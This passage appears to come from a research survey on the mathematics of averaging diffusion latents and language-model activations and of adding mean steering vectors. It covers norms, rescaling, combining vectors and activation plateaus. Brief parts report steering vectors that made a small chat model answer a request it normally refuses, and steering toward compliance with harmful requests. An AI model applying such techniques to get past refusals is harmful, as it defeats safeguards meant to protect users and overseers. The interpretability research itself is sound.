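Bodin and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect such cases. For every value, the test compares the share of entries below that value with the share expected from a bell curve. Its result is the largest gap between the two, which is about 0.84 for the constant vector and would typically be less than 0.01 for a real latent of this size.

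The test also helped with latents inverted from real photos. Some of them reproduced their photo well but failed the test, and spherical interpolation between such latents often gave poor images. Leaving these latents out avoided many of the poor images. But the test ignores the order of the entries, so a real latent would still pass if its entries were sorted from smallest to largest, although a random draw would almost never come out sorted.

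Averages of real latents can fail in a similar way to the constant vector in the counterexample, even though none of them looks like one. In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) averaged the latents of up to 96 photos from one ImageNet class, such as tree frogs, in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5. Plain averages soon gave washed-out images. Rescaling them to the typical norm worked for small groups, but large groups still gave degenerate images even though the norm was correct.

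Averages of fresh Gaussian latents did not degenerate at any group size, so the inverted latents must have differed from Gaussian draws in some way. The photos may have differed too much from the tree frogs the model generates. To check, Landolsi and Kahl generated images with the model, added a little noise and inverted them, but averages of the resulting latents still failed.

They found that the inverted latents share a small bias. Write each latent as zᵢ = d + eᵢ, where d is the bias and eᵢ is independent Gaussian noise. Averaging n latents leaves d unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. Restoring the norm then enlarges both:

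rescaled average ≈ √n · d + e′

where e′ has the size of ordinary noise. Suppose the bias adds 0.05 to every entry. This lengthens a single latent by about 0.1%, which nobody would notice. In an average of 64, rescaling multiplies everything by about 7.4, so the bias becomes about 0.37 per entry. (The factor is slightly less than √64 because the bias itself now accounts for a noticeable part of the norm.) Landolsi and Kahl measured the bias in rescaled averages for several classes, and it grew roughly in proportion to √n, with a few outliers.

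They aren't certain where the bias comes from. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a known flaw that leaves the image in the supposedly pure noise at about 7% of its original strength. Version 3.5 doesn't have this flaw, but its averages still degenerate.

Landolsi and Kahl address this by treating the two parts separately. A latent consists of several channels, each a grid of numbers. They take the mean of each channel as an estimate of d, subtract it, rescale only the remainder and then add the average channel means back. In a test on 10 classes with up to 64 photos per average, this greatly reduced the loss of quality, both by FID and by a second measure based on image embeddings. Averages of very many photos still had oversaturated colours and lost detail. They acknowledge that FID doesn't always agree with human judgement, but they were measuring gross failures rather than fine differences in quality.

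This result also limits what we can conclude from the 44.6% that simple rescaling achieved in the earlier experiment. Four fifths of the averages in that experiment combined only three or five photos, too few to enlarge a small bias much, while the mean vectors researchers use for steering often combine hundreds of activations.

Shared components can also distort a vector in ways that rescaling cannot fix. White made a "smile vector" for faces by subtracting the mean latent of unsmiling faces from the mean latent of smiling ones. When he used it to remove smiles, the faces also became more male, because women in the photo collection smiled more often than men. He fixed this by repeating some photos until smiling was equally common among women and men.

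### Rescaling around the mean

The general correction starts from independent examples x₁, …, xₙ of a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ (the table of how each entry varies and how the entries vary together). Their average x̄ can be written as

x̄ = μ + (x̄ − μ).

Averaging leaves μ alone and divides the covariance of the second part by n. Multiplying that part by √n restores the covariance:

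z = μ + √n · (x̄ − μ)

If the distribution is Gaussian, z has exactly the same distribution as a single example. Bodin and colleagues prove this for any weights wᵢ. With α = Σwᵢ and β = Σwᵢ², their formula is

z = (1 − α/√β) · μ + (1/√β) · Σ wᵢxᵢ.

For equal weights, α is 1 and β is 1/n, which gives the version above. They also prove that among all maps that restore the distribution, this one moves the vectors by the smallest average squared distance.

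In Stable Diffusion, μ is zero, so z is √n times the average. Language-model activations have a large shared offset, so rescaling around the mean and rescaling around the origin give very different results. Suppose activations of norm 10 consist of a shared offset of norm 7 and a perpendicular remainder of norm 7.1 that varies independently across activations. The table compares three ways of rescaling the average of 100 such activations.

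| Vector | Offset | Remainder | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single activation | 7 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Plain average | 7 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Average rescaled to norm 10 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Average times √100 | 70 | 7.1 | 70 |
| Average rescaled around the mean | 7 | 7.1 | 10 |

Rescaling the average to norm 10 gives a vector of normal length that is almost pure offset. Its cosine with the offset direction is 0.995, compared with 0.7 for a real activation. Multiplying the average by √100 restores the remainder's normal length but makes the offset ten times too large. Only rescaling around the mean gives both the offset and the remainder their normal lengths.

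The corrected vector is typical because it again contains a full-sized remainder, the part in which examples differ. But researchers usually average to remove that part. In the table, half of the corrected vector's squared norm comes from peculiarities of the hundred examples rather than from what they have in common. A vector therefore can't be both the pure mean of a varied set and a typical member of it.

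The corrected vector also isn't a very useful summary of many examples. Its remainder has a correlation of 1/√n with the remainder of any one of the n examples, which is 0.1 for a hundred examples. A researcher who only wants a typical activation of some kind might as well pick a real one at random.

The choice of μ also matters. Suppose all the examples express a concept, which adds a vector c to the general mean. If μ is the general mean, the correction multiplies c by √n along with the noise, just as simple rescaling enlarged the bias in the tree-frog latents. With a hundred examples, the concept would be ten times stronger than in natural text. If μ is instead the true mean for text with the concept, c keeps its natural strength. But the researcher was trying to estimate that mean, and the estimate has to come from other examples, because using x̄ as μ makes the difference between them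 zero and leaves nothing to rescale.

The guarantee also depends on the Gaussian assumption. For other distributions, the correction restores the mean and covariance but not necessarily the shape. For example, if someone averaged the activations of many randomly chosen days of the week and applied the correction, the result would land in a roughly Gaussian cloud around the centre of the circle of days, often outside all seven clusters.

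### Steering vectors that write code

In an informal test with a language model, an average recovered after simple rescaling. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 entries. He started with a vector of norm 7 that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. He then searched for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so also made the model write code, even for a request it normally refuses.

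The new vectors were much longer than the original, with norms of about 20. When Jacob G-W scaled some of them down to norm 7, the model refused the request as usual. Averages didn't work well either. The model sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused with the average of the first two vectors, complied in ordinary prose with the average of the first three, and refused with the average of the first twenty.

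A reader suggested that the averages failed simply because they were too short. The average of twenty perpendicular vectors of norm 20 has a norm of about 4.5, which is below the norm of 7 at which single vectors had failed. Jacob G-W then multiplied the average of the first n vectors by √n, which brings the norm back to about 20, and reported that the model wrote code again.

The plain averages apparently failed because they were too short, but it is slightly surprising that they needed rescaling at all. If a vector's effect were proportional to its length, and the effects of several vectors added up, twenty vectors, each at a twentieth of its strength, would together have the full effect of one. The same would be true if every vector contained an equal amount of a single "code" direction, because averaging would preserve that part.

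The results fit better if the effect grows faster than the length. For example, if the effect grew with the square of the length and the vectors didn't interact, the average of n vectors would have 1/n of the full effect, and multiplying the average by √n would restore the full effect. A single vector at norm 7 would have about 12% of the full effect, and the average of two would have half, which matches the mixed outputs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

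The evidence is also thin. Jacob G-W judged the outputs mostly by reading them, mainly for one request, and he described the result of rescaling in a brief comment without saying how often it worked. He did not report trying other multipliers, so a factor somewhat smaller or larger than √n might have worked as well. The vectors came from an optimisation procedure, not from averaging natural activations, so they had no natural length to return to. Rescaling restored the strength of the steering, but he did not test whether the steered activations resembled natural ones.

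## What does adding a mean vector do to an activation?

Adding a mean vector to an activation usually changes the activation's length and direction. A single number, the strength α, controls both changes.

### The length and direction of the sum

The squared norm of the steered activation is

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²‖v‖².

Let c₀ be the concept score before steering, meaning the cosine between h and v. With the relative strength r = ‖αv‖/‖h‖ and a positive α, this becomes

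‖h + αv‖ = ‖h‖ · √(1 + 2rc₀ + r²)

and the new concept score is

(c₀ + r) / √(1 + 2rc₀ + r²).

If v is perpendicular to h, c₀ is 0, so adding v increases the norm by a factor of √(1 + r²) and turns the activation by arctan(r). The original content keeps its full length in the residual stream. But the next layer normalises its input, and in that normalised copy the original content is 1/√(1 + r²) of the size it would have been without v.

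| r | Norm | Turn | Original content kept | Concept score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | ×1.00 | 6° | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | ×1.12 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | ×1.41 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | ×2.24 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Weak steering removes very little of the original content. At r = 0.1 the loss is about half a percent, because for small r the loss grows in proportion to r² while the concept score grows in proportion to r. At higher strengths, each gain in the concept score removes more of the original content. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 raises the concept score by 0.18 and lowers the original content by 0.26, and a concept score of 0.99 needs r ≈ 7.

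Addition can also shorten an activation. If c₀ is negative, the sum is shorter than h as long as r is below −2c₀. For example, if c₀ = −0.5 and r = 0.5, the norm falls to 87% of its original value and the concept score becomes zero, because the added vector cancels the component of h that points the opposite way.

### Does normalisation make the length irrelevant?

Every attention and MLP layer normalises its input, so the change in norm doesn't affect the next layer. But the residual stream itself keeps its new length. Later updates have roughly their usual size, so they make up a smaller share of the stream if it is longer and a larger share if it is shorter.

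Suppose a natural activation has norm 10 and eight blocks remain, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. If each of the 16 layers adds an update of norm 2 that is perpendicular to the activation and to the other updates, the sum of the updates has norm 8.

| Activation at the intervention | Norm | Norm after 16 updates | Final cosine with that activation | Final cosine with the updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
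| Natural | 10 | 12.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Perpendicular vector added, r = 2 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Replaced by a short mean | 1 | 8.1 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

In the lengthened stream, the later layers have about half their normal influence on the final direction. After replacement with a short mean, the next layer receives an input of normal size, but later updates soon reduce the mean's own content to a very small part of the stream. This makes replacement harder to use as a diagnostic, because a change in the output may come from losing token-specific information or from the examples' shared content fading too fast.

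For simplicity, this example assumes that the updates stay the same size and don't depend on the steering. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the effect of activation length in seven real models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At three quarters of each model's depth, they rotated every activation until its concept score was 0.7, then multiplied it by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The next layer receives the same input in all four cases. Yet perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 1.8 times as high with a factor of 1.0 as with 1.2, while the measures of the steered behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points.

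They suggest that a fixed norm leaves too little room for other information once the concept takes up much of the activation. For example, if an activation starts out perpendicular to the concept, turning it to a score of 0.7 at a fixed norm shortens its original content to 71% of its length, while later updates stay the same size. Multiplying by 1.2 brings that content back to 86%. The experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason, though. Length also mattered less when Aparin and Gaintseva added one fixed vector to every token, since shrinking the results back to their original norms made little difference to perplexity.

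### Unequal effects on different tokens

Researchers usually add the same αv to every token they steer, but tokens' activations differ in norm and in how strongly they already express the concept. The table shows what happens to five tokens when the added vector has length 5.

| Token | Norm | Concept score before | r | Concept score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
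| Unusually short | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Already expresses the concept | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Expresses the opposite | 10 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| First token of the text | 500 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If natural activations rarely score above 0.5, adding this vector pushes two of the tokens out of the natural range, while another barely expresses the concept. A larger α would strengthen the concept in that token but push the other two further out.

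Adding a difference of means with α = 1 moves the average contrasting activation exactly onto the average activation for the concept. But it also moves activations that already show the concept by the same amount in the same direction, which may put them in a region with no natural activations.

The strength needed for a given score γ can be calculated token by token. Addition changes the part of h along v and leaves the perpendicular part alone. The ratio between the two parts must end up at γ/√(1 − γ²), which gives

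r = γ · √(1 − c₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − c₀.

To reach a target score of 0.5, a token that starts at 0 needs r ≈ 0.58. A token that starts at 0.4 needs only 0.13, and one that starts at −0.4 needs 0.93, about seven times as much as the token at 0.4.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much activation norms vary by expressing their standard deviation as a percentage of their average. For the last token of a prompt, this was 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B, which they attribute to Gemma's different placement of normalisation layers. For generated tokens, it was 11 to 16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma and 90% in the one Llama model without instruction tuning. When all the prompt tokens were pooled, it was between 100% and 479%, largely because the first few tokens have very different norms from the rest.

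So in most of these models, differences in norm between generated tokens have only a moderate effect on the concept score. At r = 1 and c₀ = 0, a norm 12% above average lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.67, and a norm 12% below average raises it to 0.75. With Gemma's variation of 53%, the scores are 0.55 and 0.91. Differences in the starting score add further variation. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose a fixed vector's strength so that the *average* score was on target, the scores of individual tokens still varied widely.

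### Normal in every direction, but not together

An activation can have an ordinary value along each of several directions and still be a combination of values that never occurs. Suppose one direction measures how angry a text is and another measures how negative it is. The values along each direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and because angry texts are nearly always negative, the two values have a correlation of 0.95.

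A calm, positive text might sit at (−1, −1). Adding 2.5 units of anger alone moves it to (1.5, −1). Each value is still within 1.5 standard deviations of its mean, but the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a difference of 2.5 is nearly eight standard deviations from the mean. The network would almost never produce such an activation. Checking the features one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would checking the norm, because the ordinary point (1.3, 1.25) has the same norm.

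A difference of means gives some protection against unnatural combinations of features. If the angry examples are also more negative, the vector contains both features, perhaps as (2.5, 2.4), and adding it moves the calm text to (1.5, 1.4), which is an ordinary combination. Researchers lose this protection when they match the two sets on negativity to isolate the anger. The resulting vector represents anger more cleanly, but adding it is more likely to create an unnatural combination.

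Curved representations cause a similar failure. Language models represent the weekdays on a circle, and the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves one day forward only when added to Monday. If the days are evenly spaced, adding it to Thursday gives a point between the directions of Wednesday and Thursday, 1.76 times the circle's radius from its center, rather than Friday.

Aparin and Gaintseva turned the part of each activation perpendicular to the concept towards another direction, without changing its length. This left the activation's norm and concept score unchanged, but the output still got worse as the angle increased. Perplexity rose, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, generally fell.

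Turning the activations also removed some of each token's own content, so the damage may not have come from the activations being unnatural. Turns towards random directions did the least damage, and turns towards the directions in which natural activations vary most did the most. If distance from the natural distribution were the main cause, we would expect roughly the reverse, because a step of a given length is more unusual in a direction with little natural variation. Later layers may instead respond more strongly to the directions that ordinary text uses.

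### Adding several mean vectors

A sum of k vectors is k times as long as their mean. If each has norm a and their average pairwise cosine is c, the sum has norm

a · √(k + k(k − 1)c).

The norm of the sum of k added vectors grows as √k if the vectors are perpendicular and as k if they all point the same way. Normalisation then rescales the total to a fixed length, so each extra vector shrinks the contributions of the others and of the original activation, even when the vectors are perpendicular. The table assumes that each vector has r = 0.5 and is perpendicular to the activation and to the other vectors.

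| Vectors added | Combined r | Original content kept | Score of each concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Increasing the strength can raise these scores only up to a limit. The squared cosines between an activation and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k equally strong concepts can each score at most 1/√k. For five concepts this limit is 0.45, and an activation that reaches it has no original content left.

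Mean vectors often overlap because raw means all contain the shared offset that Jorgensen and colleagues subtract. A sum of k raw means therefore contains the offset k times. If the offset has norm 7 and the concept part of each mean has norm 2, adding five raw means adds 35 units of offset and only 2 units of each concept. Averaging them instead gives 7 units of offset and 0.4 of each concept, which is the same ratio, so researchers have to subtract the offset before combining the vectors.

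Differences of means can also overlap. If several concepts use the same contrasting examples, their vectors all contain the same −μ₋ term. When the centred means, including μ₋, are perpendicular and equally long, any two of these differences have a cosine of 0.5. The sum of five is then 3.9 times as long as one of them, compared with 2.2 times for perpendicular vectors.

### Tests with several steering vectors

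In an early test, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*) merged difference-of-means vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and agreeableness. They tried eight variants, taking the sum or the mean of the vectors, with or without the best strength for each behaviour, and adding or subtracting the result. Merging was largely unsuccessful. Only short-sightedness showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and opposition to immigration tended to fall when they added the merged vector and rise when they subtracted it.

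A mean of five vectors contains each one at a fifth of its strength, which explains some of the weak results but not the reversed effect. That effect may come from overlap between the behaviours.

Adding the five vectors separately, one at each of five neighbouring layers, worked better than merging them. The vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking worked about as well as they did alone, though the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. But the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so by the last of these layers it contains all five vectors anyway. The comparison also favoured separate layers, because van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths there but only a few fixed combinations for the merged vector.

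In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that plain addition can work. In four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they steered the language of the answer, its brevity, and compliance with harmful requests. They scaled each vector to norm 1 and multiplied it by a strength α, so α alone set the length added. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best. Adding two vectors together produced both intended effects, and adding all three partly worked.

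Kang and colleagues connect this success to the vectors being nearly perpendicular. Combining the language and brevity vectors worked less reliably at later layers, where the cosine between them was higher. This fits the algebra, but they tested only two pairs and one triple, and other things also change from layer to layer. A successful combination could still produce flawed text. One of their examples is a very short German answer about vaccines with several grammatical errors.

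Plain addition did much worse when Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues tested it in *ORBIT* (2026). They steered three models towards one, two or three qualities at once, adding all the vectors at a single layer. The qualities were the five conversational tones in the ToneBank benchmark and five traits from another, TraitFactory, such as humour, empathy and deception. A language model rated the answers, and the table shows the average share of the intended qualities that improved.

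| Model and benchmark | One quality | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 95% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 93% | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 97% | 56% | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 100% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 93% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 97% | 58% | 58% |

For two traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's text gives 32%, but its table gives 42%. For each combination, Ghasemi and colleagues chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent. If coherence limits the total length added, each vector's share shrinks as more are added, so we should expect some decline. Without this tuning, adding two trait vectors to Qwen-2.5-7B at α = 1 cut the coherence rating from 93.2 to 28.5 out of 100, and the traits became weaker than with no steering.

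The figures for different numbers of qualities aren't strictly comparable. Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of the five tones, so the average rating without steering should be about the same however many tones they targeted. But in Llama-3.2-3B this average rose from 3.8 out of 10 for single tones to 5.2 for three, which suggests the ratings depended on how many tones the judge had to consider. A quality whose rating didn't change also counts as not improved.

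At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so a plain sum would weight some traits more than others for no good reason. Scaling the vectors to equal length fixes this but doesn't change the angles between them. At layer 14, the vectors for the concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, and those for the casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46. If each vector has norm 1, the sum of the first pair has a component of 0.55 along each of its two vectors, and the sum of the second pair has a component of 1.46 along each of its own.

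Excess length can't fully explain these failures. Ghasemi and colleagues also steered towards empathy and sycophancy with two successive norm-preserving rotations. The text stayed coherent, but sycophancy remained at about its unsteered level. Some qualities may also be hard to combine by any method. For example, an expert answer usually needs more words than a concise one.

Researchers have tried to reduce the overlap before adding. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes two ways of combining vectors for style traits. One makes the vectors perpendicular and adds them with individual strengths, and the other averages vectors of norm 1 and multiplies the result by α. Making the vectors perpendicular stops them from reinforcing or cancelling each other, but it turns at least one away from the direction found for its trait. Averaging gives each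 of k traits a strength of only α/k, so at the same α, each of five traits gets a fifth of the strength that a single trait would get.

The vectors' strengths can also vary during generation. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) combines difference-of-means vectors with gates, which are trained functions that adjust the strengths to the context. This preserved more of the models' general knowledge than constant strengths did. It also kept the models' internal states closer to those produced by prompting for the same qualities, which is more direct evidence of natural activations than a normal length would be.

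## Do networks process unnatural activations differently from natural ones?

Networks process unnatural activations differently from natural ones, and the difference can show within a single layer. The most direct evidence comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who compared natural and artificial activations in the open models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Most layers responded differently to the artificial activations, even though all of these had roughly natural lengths and some also had the natural mean and covariance.

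### Moving an activation round a circle

The test starts with an activation x and a direction u of length 1 that is perpendicular to it. The researchers then move the activation along the path

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x rescaled to length 1. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the point travels round a circle centred on the origin, passing −x halfway. Its norm never changes, so any change in what the following layers do must come from its direction.

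Finlayson and colleagues feed each point on the circle into one or more layers and measure norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the norm of the output divided by the norm of the input, and speed is how fast the output moves as θ changes. The layers pull neighbouring activations apart where the speed is high and push them closer together where it is low, so a small displacement matters less afterwards in low-speed regions.

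In some experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except the start-of-document marker to isolate the effect of the MLP layers. Norm growth around natural activations looked similar when they kept the full text.

They made three kinds of artificial activation:

| Kind | How to make one | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-matched | Pick a random direction and scale it to a randomly drawn natural length | Average and spread of the norms |
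| Shuffled | Take each entry from a different natural activation | Mean and spread of each entry |
| Gaussian | Draw from a multivariate bell curve | Mean, spread and all correlations between pairs of entries |

Shuffled and Gaussian activations have about the right length without rescaling, because both methods preserve the mean and the total variance. Shuffling destroys the correlations between entries, so it produces unnatural combinations, such as one that represents text as very angry but not negative. Gaussian activations keep those correlations but lose more complicated structure, such as clusters and circles.

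### The right statistics are not enough

Finlayson and colleagues found that norms grew modestly in a region around a natural activation and much more on either side. The activation often sat on a small bump in the middle of this region. Norm-matched activations did not fall into such a region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations did, but mostly without the bump, and at many layers they came out shorter than they went in.

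A loss of norm is surprising, because a layer's update shortens an activation only if the update points far enough in the opposite direction, which would hardly ever happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. The layer must be writing something that partly cancels the activation.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well norm growth separates the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher growth than a randomly chosen artificial one. A value of 0.5 means that growth separates them no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

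| Model | Gaussian, best layer | Gaussian, median layer | Gaussian, worst layer | Shuffled, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.618 | 0.990 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.478 | 0.998 |

Choosing the best of 13 to 15 layers always exaggerates the separation a little, but the medians show that it doesn't depend on one layer scoring well by chance. The separation was weakest at the last layer in Llama and Qwen and at the first in OLMo.

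So an activation with a natural norm, mean and covariance can still be recognisably unnatural. This limits what rescaling around the mean can achieve, because an average of many independent activations is still roughly Gaussian after rescaling, by the central limit theorem. It would therefore closely resemble the Gaussian activations that these layers treat differently from natural ones. Nobody seems to have tested rescaled averages directly, but there is little reason to expect the layers to treat them as natural.

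The norm growth of the artificial activations gradually approached the natural rate over successive layers. In Llama, the norm-matched kind grew very fast at first, then slowly, and then at about the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which successive layers move an activation back towards natural regions. Dilution by later updates could explain part of this, but not the loss of norm. Even if an activation ends up in a natural region, that region may not fit the text.

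### Plateaus around natural activations

Earlier experiments had suggested that small displacements of an activation have little effect on a network's output. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports how much GPT-2 Small's predictions changed when activations at its first layer were rotated in random directions. Starting from real activations, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Starting from random activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Researchers call the region around a real activation where predictions barely change an activation plateau.

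For a perpendicular vector, 40 degrees corresponds to r ≈ 0.84. That is a very large displacement to have almost no effect. The consequences of being off-manifold are therefore a matter of degree. (The figure of 40 degrees comes from one small model, ten-token texts and random directions, so it isn't a safe limit for steering.)

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, then switched abruptly to the second's. For others, it changed fairly steadily, so not every pair of activations has a sharp boundary between them.

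The plateaus grew flatter and the boundaries sharper with each layer. Freezing the output of the attention layers at its average changed little, but freezing the MLP layers removed the plateaus completely. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and got almost the same curves. The plateaus therefore aren't simply a result of normalisation discarding length, although that version originally had LayerNorm and might have kept some behaviour from it.

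In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that stable regions appear during training and become more sharply defined with further training or in larger models, which suggests that networks learn them.

Finlayson and colleagues found a similar pattern with their circle. When it passed through two natural activations, the speed was low near each and high in between, which they call a velocity barrier. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one low-speed region with no barrier. Barrier height separated natural from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984. The difference in speed appeared only over several layers, which fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

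Artificial activations can also pass one test of naturalness and fail another. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from the components found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few recurring components. With suitable choices, these activations behaved like real ones in their sensitivity to perturbations, but they had no plateaus like those around real activations.

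### Mean vectors leave the plateau sooner

Random displacements model steering poorly, because a mean vector points in a direction that the network uses. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested differences of means for 33 contrasts, such as male and female, rich and poor, and different languages. They rotated activations towards these directions in an early layer and measured how far they had to rotate before the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. In their main example, the response crossed the threshold at a smaller angle for the wealth and gender directions than for random ones.

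They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. Suppose a displacement has length a₁ along one direction and a₂ along another, perpendicular direction, and that either direction alone crosses the threshold at length 1. They modelled the boundary as

a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, so a mixture of the two directions crosses at the same total length as either direction alone. If p is larger, a mixture must be longer to cross. The median p was 2.30 for differences of means and about 2 for random directions. When the researchers repeated the measurement in six models, the average p was above 2 in all of them.

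The effect is statistically clear but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5% longer than a single direction to cross the threshold. If each direction had an independent threshold, the mixture would have to be 41% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value of p may be higher, because a measured direction only approximates the one the model uses. When they rotated the directions away from the originals, p fell steadily towards 2.

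In one control especially relevant to mean vectors, they averaged 30 differences between unrelated activations, which gives a difference of means that represents no concept. The median p was 2.02, about the same as for a random direction. Averaging natural activations therefore doesn't by itself produce a direction that the network is especially sensitive to.

The researchers connect their results to a theory that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions and must suppress the resulting interference. They acknowledge that natural activations might instead occupy a curved region, with the layers moving slightly displaced activations back onto it. The measurements don't show which explanation is correct.

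### Steering from English into Chinese

If natural activations occupy separate low-speed regions, or basins, steering might work by moving an activation from one basin into another. A steering vector that is too short would leave the activation in its original basin, and one that is too long would move it past the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English into Chinese.

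They averaged layer 16 activations over Chinese Wikipedia articles and over English ones, then subtracted the English average from the Chinese one. Along the resulting direction, natural activations usually had two basins. As they moved an activation from the first basin to the second, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese.

They used these basins to set the strength for each token:

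1. Find the basin that contains the original activation.
2. Search along the steering direction, up to a maximum strength, for other points where the speed is at a minimum.
3. Choose the strength that moves the activation to the deepest of these minima.
4. If there is no other minimum in that direction but there is one in the opposite direction, don't steer. This often means that the output is already in Chinese.
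5. If there is no other minimum in either direction, use a fixed strength tuned in advance. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

The comparison covered 10,000 tokens of general web text, while the fixed strength had been tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The table gives the shares of most likely next tokens that were in Chinese and in other languages. The rest, such as punctuation, belong to no language.

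| Strength | Not Chinese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means as it is (α = 1) | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Strength set per token | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible strength per token | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The last row comes from an oracle that tried many strengths on each token and kept the most successful one, so it shows the limit for this vector. Even the oracle failed on some tokens, mainly when the model was in the middle of a word.

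Ordinary tuning removed 10.6 of the 14.8 percentage points between the first row and the oracle, and setting the strength per token removed another 1.6. On held-out Wikipedia text, where the tuned strength was better suited to the data, setting it per token removed only 0.6 points, from 11.2% to 10.6%. The differences were statistically significant in both cases.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the basins play an active part in what the model computes. The result supports this, but a rule that adapts to each token might also do better than a fixed strength because tokens differ in their norms and in how close they already are to Chinese. The experiment included no other rule that accounts for these differences, and it measured only the language of the next token, not whether the model went on to write good Chinese.

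An activation can reach a basin and still be unnatural. Gaussian activations also lie in low-speed regions, but their norms grow differently from those of natural activations. The per-token rule finds a place where the output is stable and in the right language, which may be enough for steering.

### When correction works against steering

Correction protects the output from random displacements, but it can also remove the effect that a researcher wants. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families of open models. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. The additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, a layer removes about a fifth of what the previous layer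 added. Additions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by changing the strength of the first layer's addition before it reached the second. The cancellation grew roughly in proportion to the strength, up to double the normal strength. When they removed the addition completely, the second layer in some cases partly restored it.

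The cancellation was also selective. The researchers approximated the second layer by a linear function and measured its response to the directions that mattered most in the first layer's addition. The response was near −1 for many of these directions, so the layer removed nearly all of the input along them, and near 0.5 for others, where it increased the input by about half.

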